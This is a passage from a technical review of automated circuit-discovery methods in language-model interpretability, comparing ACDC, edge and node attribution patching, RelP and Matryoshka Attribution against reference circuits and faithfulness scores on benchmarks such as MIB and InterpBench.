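|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, edges | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI, nodes | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Greater-Than, edges | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than, nodes | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| Docstring, edges | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring, nodes | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |

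ACDC has the largest area in every row. HISP can't drop a single edge between two selected nodes, so evaluating the methods on nodes instead of edges should be fairer to it. But on both GPT-2 tasks HISP did even worse on nodes than on edges, so its extra edges don't explain why it trailed ACDC.

The methods ranked differently when Conmy and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with each task's own metric. ACDC's edge area fell to 0.589 on IOI and 0.461 on Greater-Than, while HISP reached 0.836 and 0.706. With a task metric, ACDC removes every edge that works against the right answer, although the reference IOI circuit includes such edges. Some of the resulting IOI circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

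ACDC's results also depended on the values it used to replace activations. Two of the test models came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so their circuits are known exactly. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but its areas were 0.679 and 0.200 when it used activations from corrupted inputs. On IOI, switching from corrupted inputs to zeros lowered ACDC's area from 0.869 to 0.539.

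HISP's figures are less trustworthy than the others. With the task metrics, its areas for zeros and for corrupted inputs agree to three decimals on all five tasks, even though the two settings use different formulas, so one set of results may appear twice. The KL divergence has a zero gradient on the clean run, so HISP's ranking under that metric must come from rounding errors or from a gradient taken elsewhere.

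No method is best under all these settings. With the KL divergence for the three language tasks, the average edge area over all five tasks is 0.717 for ACDC, 0.709 for HISP and 0.657 for subnetwork probing. With task metrics throughout, the averages are 0.580 for ACDC, 0.724 for HISP and 0.636 for subnetwork probing. Atkinson and Prakash report different overall figures, 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for subnetwork probing, and call ACDC's results relatively poor. They value the paper more for the idea of testing automatic methods against known circuits.

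ACDC's best-known result comes from a single run on Greater-Than. It kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were among the 262 edges in the reference, so it recovered 26% of them. The run used the task metric, for which ACDC's area over all thresholds was only 0.461. A researcher who doesn't already know the circuit can't tell which threshold will give a result with no false positives.

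Conmy and colleagues also ran a check that needs no reference circuit. They shuffled a small model's weights so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, so any circuit found in it would be spurious. When they overwrote activations with zeros, HISP and subnetwork probing still found subgraphs that appeared to do the task. ACDC was less prone to this.

### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare EAP with ACDC on the three language tasks. They ran ACDC with both the KL divergence and the task metrics, but EAP only with the task metrics. EAP had the largest area on IOI and Greater-Than, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the largest on Docstring. They concluded that EAP does better overall.

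EAP did best on the tasks where its scores most clearly separated reference edges from other edges. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in each group.

| | Reference edges | Other edges | Ratio | Largest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.1403 | 0.0083 | 17 | EAP |
| Greater-Than | 0.0270 | 0.0022 | 12 | EAP |
| Docstring | 0.8054 | 0.2127 | 4 | ACDC with KL divergence |

On IOI, only six edges outside the reference have scores above 0.25 in magnitude. Docstring is also the task where EAP's estimates agree poorly with exact patching.

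These results come from three tasks, two of them in the same model, so they are weak evidence that EAP is generally more accurate than ACDC. EAP may also benefit from keeping strong edges of either sign. ACDC tends to drop edges that work against the right answer, so an IOI reference that includes them favours EAP.

### Scores by head role

Syed and colleagues also grouped the IOI edges by the role of their source head. A negative score means that corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference.

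| Role of the source head | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | −0.0909 | 0.2849 |
| Negative Name Mover | 0.3110 | 0.3851 |
| S-Inhibition | −0.0224 | 0.0457 |
| Induction | −0.0117 | 0.0975 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.0001 | 0.0584 |
| Previous Token | 0.0021 | 0.0819 |

The attribution signs for the heads closest to the output match the hand analysis. The Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the correct answer. The Induction and Duplicate Token heads detect the repeated "John", and the Previous Token heads supply information to the Induction heads.

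The earlier heads can still be important even though their mean score is near zero. The scores of Duplicate Token edges vary seven times as much as those of edges outside the circuit, so many of these edges must have sizeable effects in opposite directions. EAP can still find them because it ranks each edge by the magnitude of its score. NAP might miss some of these heads because opposite edge scores cancel in a node's total. We can't tell from the table whether this happens, because each row pools several heads and a single head's scores may not cancel.

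### How reliable the references are

These tests assume that the hand-found circuit is correct, including its edges. But the original studies mostly identified heads and groups of heads, and Conmy and colleagues had to fill in many of the edges themselves.

For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next wherever Wang and colleagues had drawn an arrow between the groups. They also added all connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. The original Greater-Than circuit includes all earlier connections into the queries of certain middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the reference, so as a compromise they kept only the ones from early MLP blocks. For Docstring, they used 37 edges that Heimersheim and Janiak thought were important but had no software to test.

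They then measured how well each reference preserves the model's behaviour when everything outside it is corrupted.

| | Edges in reference | Share of graph | Metric, full model | Metric, reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 3.2% | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.8% | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring | 37 | 2.7% | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The Docstring reference fails this check because, with only its 37 edges intact, the model on average gives a wrong argument name a higher logit than the correct one. ACDC's 258-edge circuit preserves behaviour better, with a logit difference of 0.58, but a method that found it would score lower because of the extra edges.

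Unnecessary edges in the reference can lower the area considerably. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the reference edges do nothing, and a perfect method ranks them no higher than edges outside the circuit. The probability that a random reference edge ranks above a random other edge is then

$$(1-f)\cdot 1 + f \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{f}{2}$$

If a quarter of the edges in the known circuit are unnecessary, a perfect method gets an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, about the same as ACDC's 0.869 on IOI. Connecting whole groups of heads could easily add that many unnecessary edges.

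Genuine edges missing from the reference barely affect the area under the ROC curve. If the IOI reference left out 100 of them, they would be 100 of about 32,000 edges counted as negatives and would lower a perfect method's area by at most 0.003. Missing edges have more effect on precision, the share of selected edges that are in the reference. At a low threshold, ACDC selected heads 9.2 and 11.11, which are not in the IOI circuit. These heads may be mistakes, or genuine parts of the circuit that the hand analysis missed. The second explanation has a precedent on Docstring, where ACDC found head 1.0. Heimersheim and Janiak had left that head out of their main circuit but later added it to improve performance.

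Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG by precision and recall (the true positive rate), using the top 1 to 200 edges. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG did better for both nodes and edges. On IOI, the two methods were about equal for edges, while for nodes EAP-IG was better at low recall and slightly worse at high recall. Hanna and colleagues excluded MLP blocks from the IOI scoring because their role in the manually found circuit is unclear. Conmy and colleagues counted all MLP connections as correct, so the two papers score IOI against quite different reference circuits.

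### High overlap, different behaviour

Even if the hand-found circuit is perfectly correct, a circuit that recovers most of it may not perform like the full model. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit and measured its faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit performs like the full model and 0 if it performs like the model on corrupted prompts. The faithfulness was 0.51 for Greater-Than and 0 for IOI.

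A circuit can contain the right nodes and still lack the edges between them. Missing even one edge can badly damage a circuit, as on the subject-verb agreement task. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting edges by their scores when comparing circuits, which would require researchers to publish those scores.

They also compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. For each pair of circuits, they measured overlap as the number of shared nodes (or edges) divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two. They then ran each circuit on the other's task. Overlap predicted faithfulness fairly well across all pairs, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges, but much of that correlation comes from pairs with very high or very low overlap.

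Pairs with moderate overlap were much less predictable. The circuits for naming an object's category and for naming a capital's country have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains why it handles other tasks better. The share of one circuit that the other contains captured some of the asymmetry but overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

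Edges distinguished these circuits better than nodes did. The category and capital circuits had nearly as much node overlap as variants of Greater-Than did, but not nearly as much edge overlap. Every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, while the edge overlap of unrelated tasks was often between 0.05 and 0.15. The circuits for unrelated tasks apparently share many components but connect them differently.

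### Planting a circuit in a model

Another way to get a reliable reference is to build a model around a known circuit. Tracr does this, but most of the weights in its models are zero, which makes them unlike trained networks. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary small transformers to implement given circuits. Their benchmark has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

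The method first assigns each step of the program to particular nodes of the transformer, leaving some nodes unassigned. It then trains the transformer on pairs of inputs, a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, with three losses.

| Loss | What the researchers overwrite while running $b$ | Output the transformer should give |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Nothing | The correct answer for $b$ |
| Interchange | A program step and its assigned nodes, with their values on $s$ | The program's output after the same change |
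| Strictness | An unassigned node, with its value on $s$ | The correct answer for $b$ |

The interchange loss makes the assigned nodes carry the same information as the program's steps, but it doesn't stop the unassigned nodes from contributing to the computation. When Gupta and colleagues trained models without the strictness loss, some nodes outside the circuit did affect the output. They trained their 16 main models with the strictness loss until every intervention in the validation data gave the intended output.

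The guarantee is limited because the strictness loss allows an unassigned node to contribute a constant, and overwriting such nodes with zeros did change the output. The training also intervenes on nodes rather than edges, so it doesn't ensure that the model uses every edge between two assigned nodes. This is a particular problem for the IOI model, where each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer. The four heads in a layer can divide that step's computation in any way, so some edges between layers that the circuit connects may have no effect.

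Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on their 16 main models, scoring them at the edge level. ACDC did best overall, significantly better than subnetwork probing and plain EAP but not significantly different from EAP-IG. They conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, although a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

They suggest that EAP did poorly because training to perfect accuracy left the models with very small gradients. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking, so the gradients must have shrunk more for some edges than for others, or become so small that rounding mattered. EAP-IG, which also computes gradients at points away from the clean run, did not have this problem. If the small gradients come from the unusual training, EAP's poor result may not carry over to ordinary language models. The planted models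 are also tiny and perform only one task each.

### Edge and node scores on a planted circuit

Mueller and colleagues trained their own planted IOI model for MIB. It has six layers with four heads each and follows Gupta and colleagues' simplified circuit. The table gives the areas for edges. Where a method needs replacement values, they come from corrupted prompts.

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.81 |
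| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| NAP | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over the edges. The information flow routes method scores each edge by how similar the source's output is to the receiver's input, without any patching.

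Random scores would average 0.5, but here they got 0.44, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The difference between EAP and EAP-IG over inputs is smaller than that gap and probably means little. All the results come from a single model, and EAP does much better on it than Gupta and colleagues' account of their 16 models would suggest, so its performance on planted circuits seems to vary considerably between models.

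The most surprising result is exact patching's uneven performance across the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that they used fewer examples and that the method scores each edge independently.

Neither reason fully explains an area of 0.28. Using fewer examples adds noise, which should pull the area towards 0.5 rather than well below it. EAP also scores edges independently, yet it has an area of 0.73. An area of 0.28 means a circuit edge usually ranks below an edge outside the circuit, so the ranking is systematically wrong. Reversing it would give 0.72, almost the same as EAP. A sign error in this one experiment would produce that pattern, but this is speculation. Exact patching did well in the same study's behavioural test of IOI on GPT-2 Small, which suggests the implementation is sound in general. ACDC's results on Gupta and colleagues' models show that exact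 interventions can recover planted circuits.

NAP's low area is easier to explain. Each neuron it selects counts towards all the edges that leave the neuron's component, so NAP can't separate a component's useful edges from its useless ones, and a few bad scores can misplace many edges. By the counting rule used for GPT-2 Small, this model has 1,108 edges, and 67 of them leave a single head in the first layer.

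NAP gets 0.30 and EAP gets 0.73. Both use the same gradient, so the gap must come from how they combine it into scores and assign those scores to edges. Integrated gradients narrow the gap, with NAP-IG getting 0.62 and the two versions of EAP-IG getting 0.71 and 0.81. Some of the remaining difference comes from the test, which evaluates edges, while NAP-IG can only select neurons.

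## Testing whether the found circuit preserves behaviour

Researchers can compare a circuit with a reference only if someone has already worked out the reference by hand or planted it in the model. A more widely applicable test is to corrupt everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still does the task. This also tests all the selected edges together, which scores for single edges can't do.

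### Faithfulness as a ratio

To test a circuit $C$, the researcher runs the clean prompts with every edge outside $C$ set to its corrupted value and averages the metric $m$. Two other runs provide the scale: the full model $N$, with nothing corrupted, and the empty circuit $\varnothing$, with everything corrupted. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

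Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.4 with everything corrupted and 3.1 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then $2.7/3.6 = 0.75$, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the gap.

Faithfulness has no upper or lower limit. It exceeds 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully corrupted model. Because faithfulness is an average, a circuit that overshoots the full model's performance on half the prompts and falls short of it on the other half can have a faithfulness of exactly 1.

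According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers have used faithfulness for two goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do the task, and others want every component that affects the result, including those that hurt performance. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 is excellent for the first goal but poor for the second, so Mueller and colleagues replace the single number with two.

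### Scoring many circuit sizes at once

Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method builds when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line $f = 1$:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means the circuits do the task well, and a CMD near 0 means they behave like the full model. Neither metric depends on a single circuit size, so a lucky choice of size can't inflate a method's score.

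Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and join the points with straight lines. Each point then has a fixed weight, equal to half the distance between its two neighbours or, for an endpoint, half the distance to its only neighbour. The table shows two hypothetical methods.

| Share of edges | Weight | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
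| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | | **0.98** | **1.49** |
| **CMD** | | **0.02** | **0.51** |

Method A's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour when they include at least 10% of its edges. Method B's circuits exaggerate that behaviour, which raises the CPR but worsens the CMD.

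Both scores are weighted heavily towards large circuits. The three largest sizes account for 85% of the area, and the five sizes up to 2% of the edges account for 3.4%. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 2% and are perfect from 5% onwards gets a CMD of about 0.03. Yet a person could hope to understand only small circuits, and even 2% of the edges is 650 edges in GPT-2 Small and about 32,000 in Llama 3.1 8B.

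Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka Attribution*, 2026) criticise CPR for this reason, and also because overshooting at one size can make up for failure at another. They point out that a random ordering of the edges has a CPR of about 0.25. Random circuits recover almost nothing until they contain half the edges, and faithfulness is 1 at the full model, so the last interval contributes $0.5 \times (0+1)/2 = 0.25$. By the same reasoning, a random ordering has a CMD of about 0.75.

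### The MIB circuit track

The circuit track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, applies these scores to GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). It has four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt
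- science questions at school level from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), divided into an easy and a challenge set

Mueller and colleagues report results for eleven combinations of model and task, or twelve if addition and subtraction count separately. GPT-2 Small gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right, so there is little behaviour to explain on that task. They leave Qwen and Gemma out of the arithmetic task because these models split numbers into separate digits.

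Each clean prompt has a fixed corrupted partner. For IOI, a third name replaces the second mention of the subject, and for arithmetic the numbers change. The researcher searches for circuits on training prompts and scores them on separate test prompts. IOI has 10,000 training prompts, while the multiple-choice task has 110, with only 50 in each test set. Mueller and colleagues keep one test set private and use it for a public leaderboard.

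CPR is measured on circuits built from signed scores, and CMD on circuits built from the magnitudes of those scores. A method's CPR and CMD therefore describe different circuits, even though both circuits come from the same scores.

### Edge scores against node scores

The table gives CMD for five of the eleven combinations. Lower is better.

| | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, ARC Challenge |
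|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NAP | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| NAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |

EAP has a lower CMD than NAP in all eleven combinations, and the smallest difference is 0.18. EAP-IG over inputs also has a lower CMD than NAP-IG in all of them. On ARC Challenge, NAP does barely better than a random ordering.

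The replacement values can matter as much as the choice between nodes and edges. When EAP computes its scores with average activations instead of corrupted ones, its CMD on GPT-2 Small rises from 0.03 to 0.29, slightly worse than NAP-IG's. Mueller and colleagues expected averages to do worse because the test itself uses corrupted activations. But in Llama, EAP with averages still has a CMD of 0.04 on IOI, well below that of both node methods.

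### Where node scores win

CPR gives a less uniform picture. Higher is better.

| | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Llama, IOI | Gemma, multiple choice | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| NAP | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.47 | 1.69 | 0.26 |
| NAP-IG | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.71 | 1.87 | 0.26 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.85 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1.85 | 2.08 | 1.64 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

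On the multiple-choice task in Llama, both node methods beat both edge methods by a wide margin. With only 50 test prompts, this could have been chance, but NAP-IG and NAP also ranked first and second on the private test set, with scores of 1.84 and 1.69. In Gemma, NAP-IG slightly outperformed EAP-IG on the same task.

A CPR of 1.87 means the circuits exaggerate the behaviour. The full model contributes 0.25 to every CPR, which leaves 1.62 for the nine smaller circuits, whose weights sum to 0.749. Their average faithfulness is therefore about 2.2, more than twice that of a circuit that behaves like the full model. On this task too, NAP-IG matches the full model less closely than EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.33 against 0.14.

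The node methods may do well here because they select single coordinates of a component's output. They can keep the coordinates that help the answer and corrupt the rest, while an edge method has to keep or corrupt the whole vector passed along an edge. This explanation is a guess that Mueller and colleagues did not test.

### What a node costs

The benchmark needs a common measure of size for node circuits and edge circuits. Mueller and colleagues treat keeping a node as keeping all its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only some of the node's neurons (here, single coordinates of its output), each edge counts in proportion:

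$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{\text{neurons of } u \text{ in the circuit}}{\text{all neurons of } u}$$

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small has nine late heads: three Name Movers, two Negative Name Movers and four S-Inhibition Heads. These heads have 758 outgoing edges, 2.3% of the model's total, and a node circuit that includes the heads must keep all of those edges. An edge circuit could keep only 17, or 0.05% of the total: 12 from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries, and one from each of the other five heads to the logits.

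Mueller and colleagues run NAP on neurons because a single head can have more edges than a small circuit allows. The 0.1% circuit may contain only 32 edges, and head 7.3 alone has 150. One neuron of head 7.3 counts as $150/768 \approx 0.2$ edges, so a small circuit can include parts of many components.

However, splitting a head into neurons rarely lets a smaller circuit preserve the information the head passes on. Three edges carry the output of head 7.3 to the three Name Movers. A neuron circuit of the same size could keep only 15 of the head's 768 neurons, which are the coordinates of its output. Each head in GPT-2 Small uses a linear map to spread 64 numbers over these 768 coordinates, so 15 of them are unlikely to contain all the information.

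Output coordinates may also be a poor choice of neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared them with the neurons inside MLP blocks, taken right after the activation function. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of these inner neurons performed similarly to circuits of MLP output coordinates but were about 100 times smaller. NAP's poor results on MIB are therefore partly due to which neurons it scores, and a different kind of node might do better.

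The rule for measuring size is defensible because a node circuit does leave all those edges intact. Counting selected nodes as a share of all nodes would make the node circuit look larger in this example, because the nine heads are 5.7% of the sources but have only 2.3% of the edges. Someone who wants a short description might still prefer the node circuit, since it takes about 47 bits to specify which nine of 157 sources are in a circuit and about 206 bits to specify which 17 of 32,491 edges are.

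### Scoring whole heads and MLP blocks

Arora, Acharya and colleagues reran the benchmark with whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes. Their formula defines the size of a node circuit as the share of nodes it contains. The table gives CPR on validation prompts, averaged over the twelve combinations.

| Method | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean prompt only | 0.46 | not run |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 1.56 |
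| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | not run |
| RelP | 0.72 | not run |
| Exact patching, corrupting one node | 1.15 | not run |
| Exact patching, restoring one node | 0.28 | not run |

Going from five steps to ten raised the node score by 0.48 and the edge score by only 0.05, but the edge score was still 0.31 higher. Mueller and colleagues used five steps for both. If neuron scores respond in the same way, part of the gap they found comes from inaccurate gradients rather than from the choice of nodes. Nodes probably need more steps because patching a whole component is a larger change than patching one edge.

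Most of the inaccurate node scores are for MLP blocks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from their own method, which had the best CPR. Rankings from the weaker gradient methods were similar to it for attention heads but clearly different for MLP blocks. Rankings from the stronger methods, including exact patching, were closer to it for both. This fits the earlier comparisons with exact patching, in which plain attribution patching did especially badly on MLP outputs.

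### Why exact patching does not always win

Exact edge patching has the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02. In Qwen, it does worse than EAP-IG over inputs, with a CMD of 0.49 against 0.02 on IOI and 0.36 against 0.08 on multiple choice.

A CMD of 0.49 means that even quite large circuits behaved wrongly. The sizes up to 20% have a combined weight of 0.349, so circuits with a faithfulness of 0 at all of these sizes would contribute only 0.35. The rest must come from the circuit with half the edges, or from smaller circuits with faithfulness below 0 or above 2.

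Mueller and colleagues gave two reasons for exact patching's uneven results, and both may apply here. It used fewer examples, and it tested each edge separately. An edge can seem unimportant when tested alone because a backup connection does the same job, but the circuit test corrupts up to 99.9% of the edges at once, so it may corrupt the backup too. EAP-IG moves the whole input towards the corrupted prompt, so its gradients partly reflect what happens when many edges change together.

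Testing edges separately can't be the whole explanation, because plain EAP also scores each edge separately and got 0.15 on IOI in Qwen. Considering many edges at once doesn't guarantee the best result either. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over all the edges, but it got 0.20 on multiple choice in Qwen, worse than EAP's 0.07.

The direction of patching also matters. In the tests by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, corrupting one node in a clean run gave an average CPR of 1.15, while restoring one node in a corrupted run gave 0.28, about the same as a random ordering. This can happen in cases like the AND example from the theory section, where restoring only one signal has no effect. Each version took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task.

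### RelP on the benchmark

Arora, Wu and colleagues also tested RelP, which replaces nonlinear steps with linear ones in the backward pass, on the Llama tasks in MIB. They call it the best attribution method on the benchmark, but it ties with plain EAP on CMD.

| | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
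| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| NAP | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The RelP figures are for the best of several variants, and Arora, Wu and colleagues describe them as results for edges. Choosing the best variant after seeing the scores gives RelP a slight advantage over the methods in the other rows.

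The 0.01 on IOI is surprising because RelP's standard rule for attention gives every edge into a query or key a score of zero. Circuits with up to 20% of the edges would then leave those edges out, and their heads would attend as they do on the corrupted prompt, which lacks the repeated name. Such circuits could hardly reproduce the behaviour, so the best variant probably lets gradients pass through the attention weights.

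RelP does much worse with whole components as nodes. In tests by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, it averaged a CPR of 0.72, below five-step integrated gradients. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, standard RelP scored 0.25, the same as a random ordering. Using ordinary gradients through queries and keys raised that score to 1.41 but lowered the IOI score in Llama from 1.11 to 0.41, so it isn't a reliable fix. A related method, AttnLRP, passes half of the gradient through the product of queries and keys. It averaged 1.32, about as good as ten-step integrated gradients, with only one backward pass per example.

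### Learning the ranking

Arora, Acharya and colleagues propose Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking by training on circuits of many sizes. For $n$ edges (or nodes), it works as follows.

1. Give every edge a score $s_e = 0$.
2. Pick a prompt pair and a random circuit size $k$ between 1 and $n-1$.
3. Compute a mask value $\alpha_e = \sigma(s_e + c)$ for each edge. Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and the constant $c$ makes the mask values add up to $k$.
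4. Run the clean prompt with each edge carrying a mixture, $\alpha_e$ parts clean and $1-\alpha_e$ parts corrupted.
5. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the logit difference rises, and return to step 2.

A larger $k$ raises all mask values without changing their order, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. One set of scores then gives circuits of every size. Other mask-learning methods, such as Edge Pruning, need a separate training run for each size.

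The method is closely related to integrated gradients. With plain gradient descent, the first update is on average a weighted version of the integrated-gradients score minus a common average. Later updates differ because the mask by then suppresses low-scoring edges, so the gradients reflect a model without them. This gives the method some of ACDC's sensitivity to earlier removals. At the node level, a version without learning had an average CPR of 1.33, about the same as ten-step integrated gradients, while the full method reached 2.06.

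In September 2026, the edge version led MIB's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6 on the validation prompts, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

| Method | Node CPR | Edge CPR | Edge compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Node or Edge Pruning | 1.35 | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, small sizes favoured | 1.85 | 6.29 | 0.92 |

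Arora, Acharya and colleagues introduce compactness as an alternative to CPR. It replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the clean prompt's answer above the corrupted prompt's. This share can't exceed 1, so overshooting doesn't raise the score. Compactness also measures circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.1% to 1% of the edges counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%.

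Edge circuits from Matryoshka Attribution have four times the CPR of those from integrated gradients, but lower compactness. Training more often on small circuit sizes closes most of the gap in compactness. Integrated gradients was therefore already good at finding small circuits that give the right answer, and the ranking learned by Matryoshka Attribution mainly produces circuits that favour that answer more strongly.

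A CPR of 6.59 does not indicate preserved behaviour, since it implies an average faithfulness of about 8.5 for circuits smaller than the full model. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, where the CPR is 10.59, the average is about 14. Since CMD can't be less than the difference between CPR and 1, these circuits would have an average CMD above 5, far worse than a random ordering. The high CPR follows from the training objective, which raises the logit difference at all circuit sizes and so rewards removing every edge that lowers it. Training a mask to match the full model's output would be a fairer attempt at a low CMD.

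Moving from nodes to edges helps the learned method much more than the gradient method. It raises the CPR from 2.06 to 6.59 for Matryoshka Attribution, and from 1.30 to 1.61 for ten-step integrated gradients. With edges, a search that maximises the logit difference can keep a component's helpful connections and cut its harmful ones.

Learning the ranking took 5,000 backward passes per task for edges, no more than five-step integrated gradients on 1,000 examples, and 500 for nodes. With this budget, the result sometimes depended on chance. On ARC Challenge in Llama, the main training run had a CPR of 2.99 on the test prompts, while three runs averaged 2.50. The runs differed little for most other combinations of task and model.

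### The same contrast on a bias

The MIB tasks all require a correct answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) instead compares node and edge scores on an error called anchoring. Both people and language models tend to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number they saw earlier.

The test uses 100 estimation questions rewritten as multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers. The corrupted prompt begins with a sentence about a slot machine that mentions either a low or a high number, and the clean prompt has a string of X's in its place. The metric is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that matches the number. A faithful circuit therefore accounts for how much the irrelevant number changes this difference.

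Owusu and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each version with low and high numbers, for a total of eight comparisons. They set faithfulness values above 1 to 1 and negative values to 0 before computing the CPR, so overshooting does not raise the CPR and its maximum is 1.

| | Lowest CPR | Average CPR | Highest CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
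| NAP | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| NAP-IG | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| EAP-IG | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Both edge methods beat both node methods in all eight comparisons, and EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of them. The kind of exception that appeared on MIB's multiple-choice task disappears when overshooting is no longer rewarded, although the behaviour and most of the models are also different.

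Small circuits have little effect on these scores. EAP-IG's circuits could fail at every size up to 2% of the model, and its CPR could still be about 0.97. Failures in small circuits alone can't explain NAP's average of 0.51, so its circuits must still have missed part of the effect when they included 20% or 50% of the model.

The behaviour is also harder to measure than IOI. In the base Llama model, a low number changed the metric by only 0.12 on average. This change is the denominator of the faithfulness ratio, so a shift of 0.06 in the circuit's logit difference changes faithfulness by 0.5. Owusu and colleagues tested whether the metric tracks how far the model's estimates move, and found correlations between 0.18 and 0.75. The correlation was weakest for the instruction-trained Llama model with high numbers, so a circuit can score well in that case and still explain little of the anchoring.

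## Repeating the search on other inputs and comparing the results

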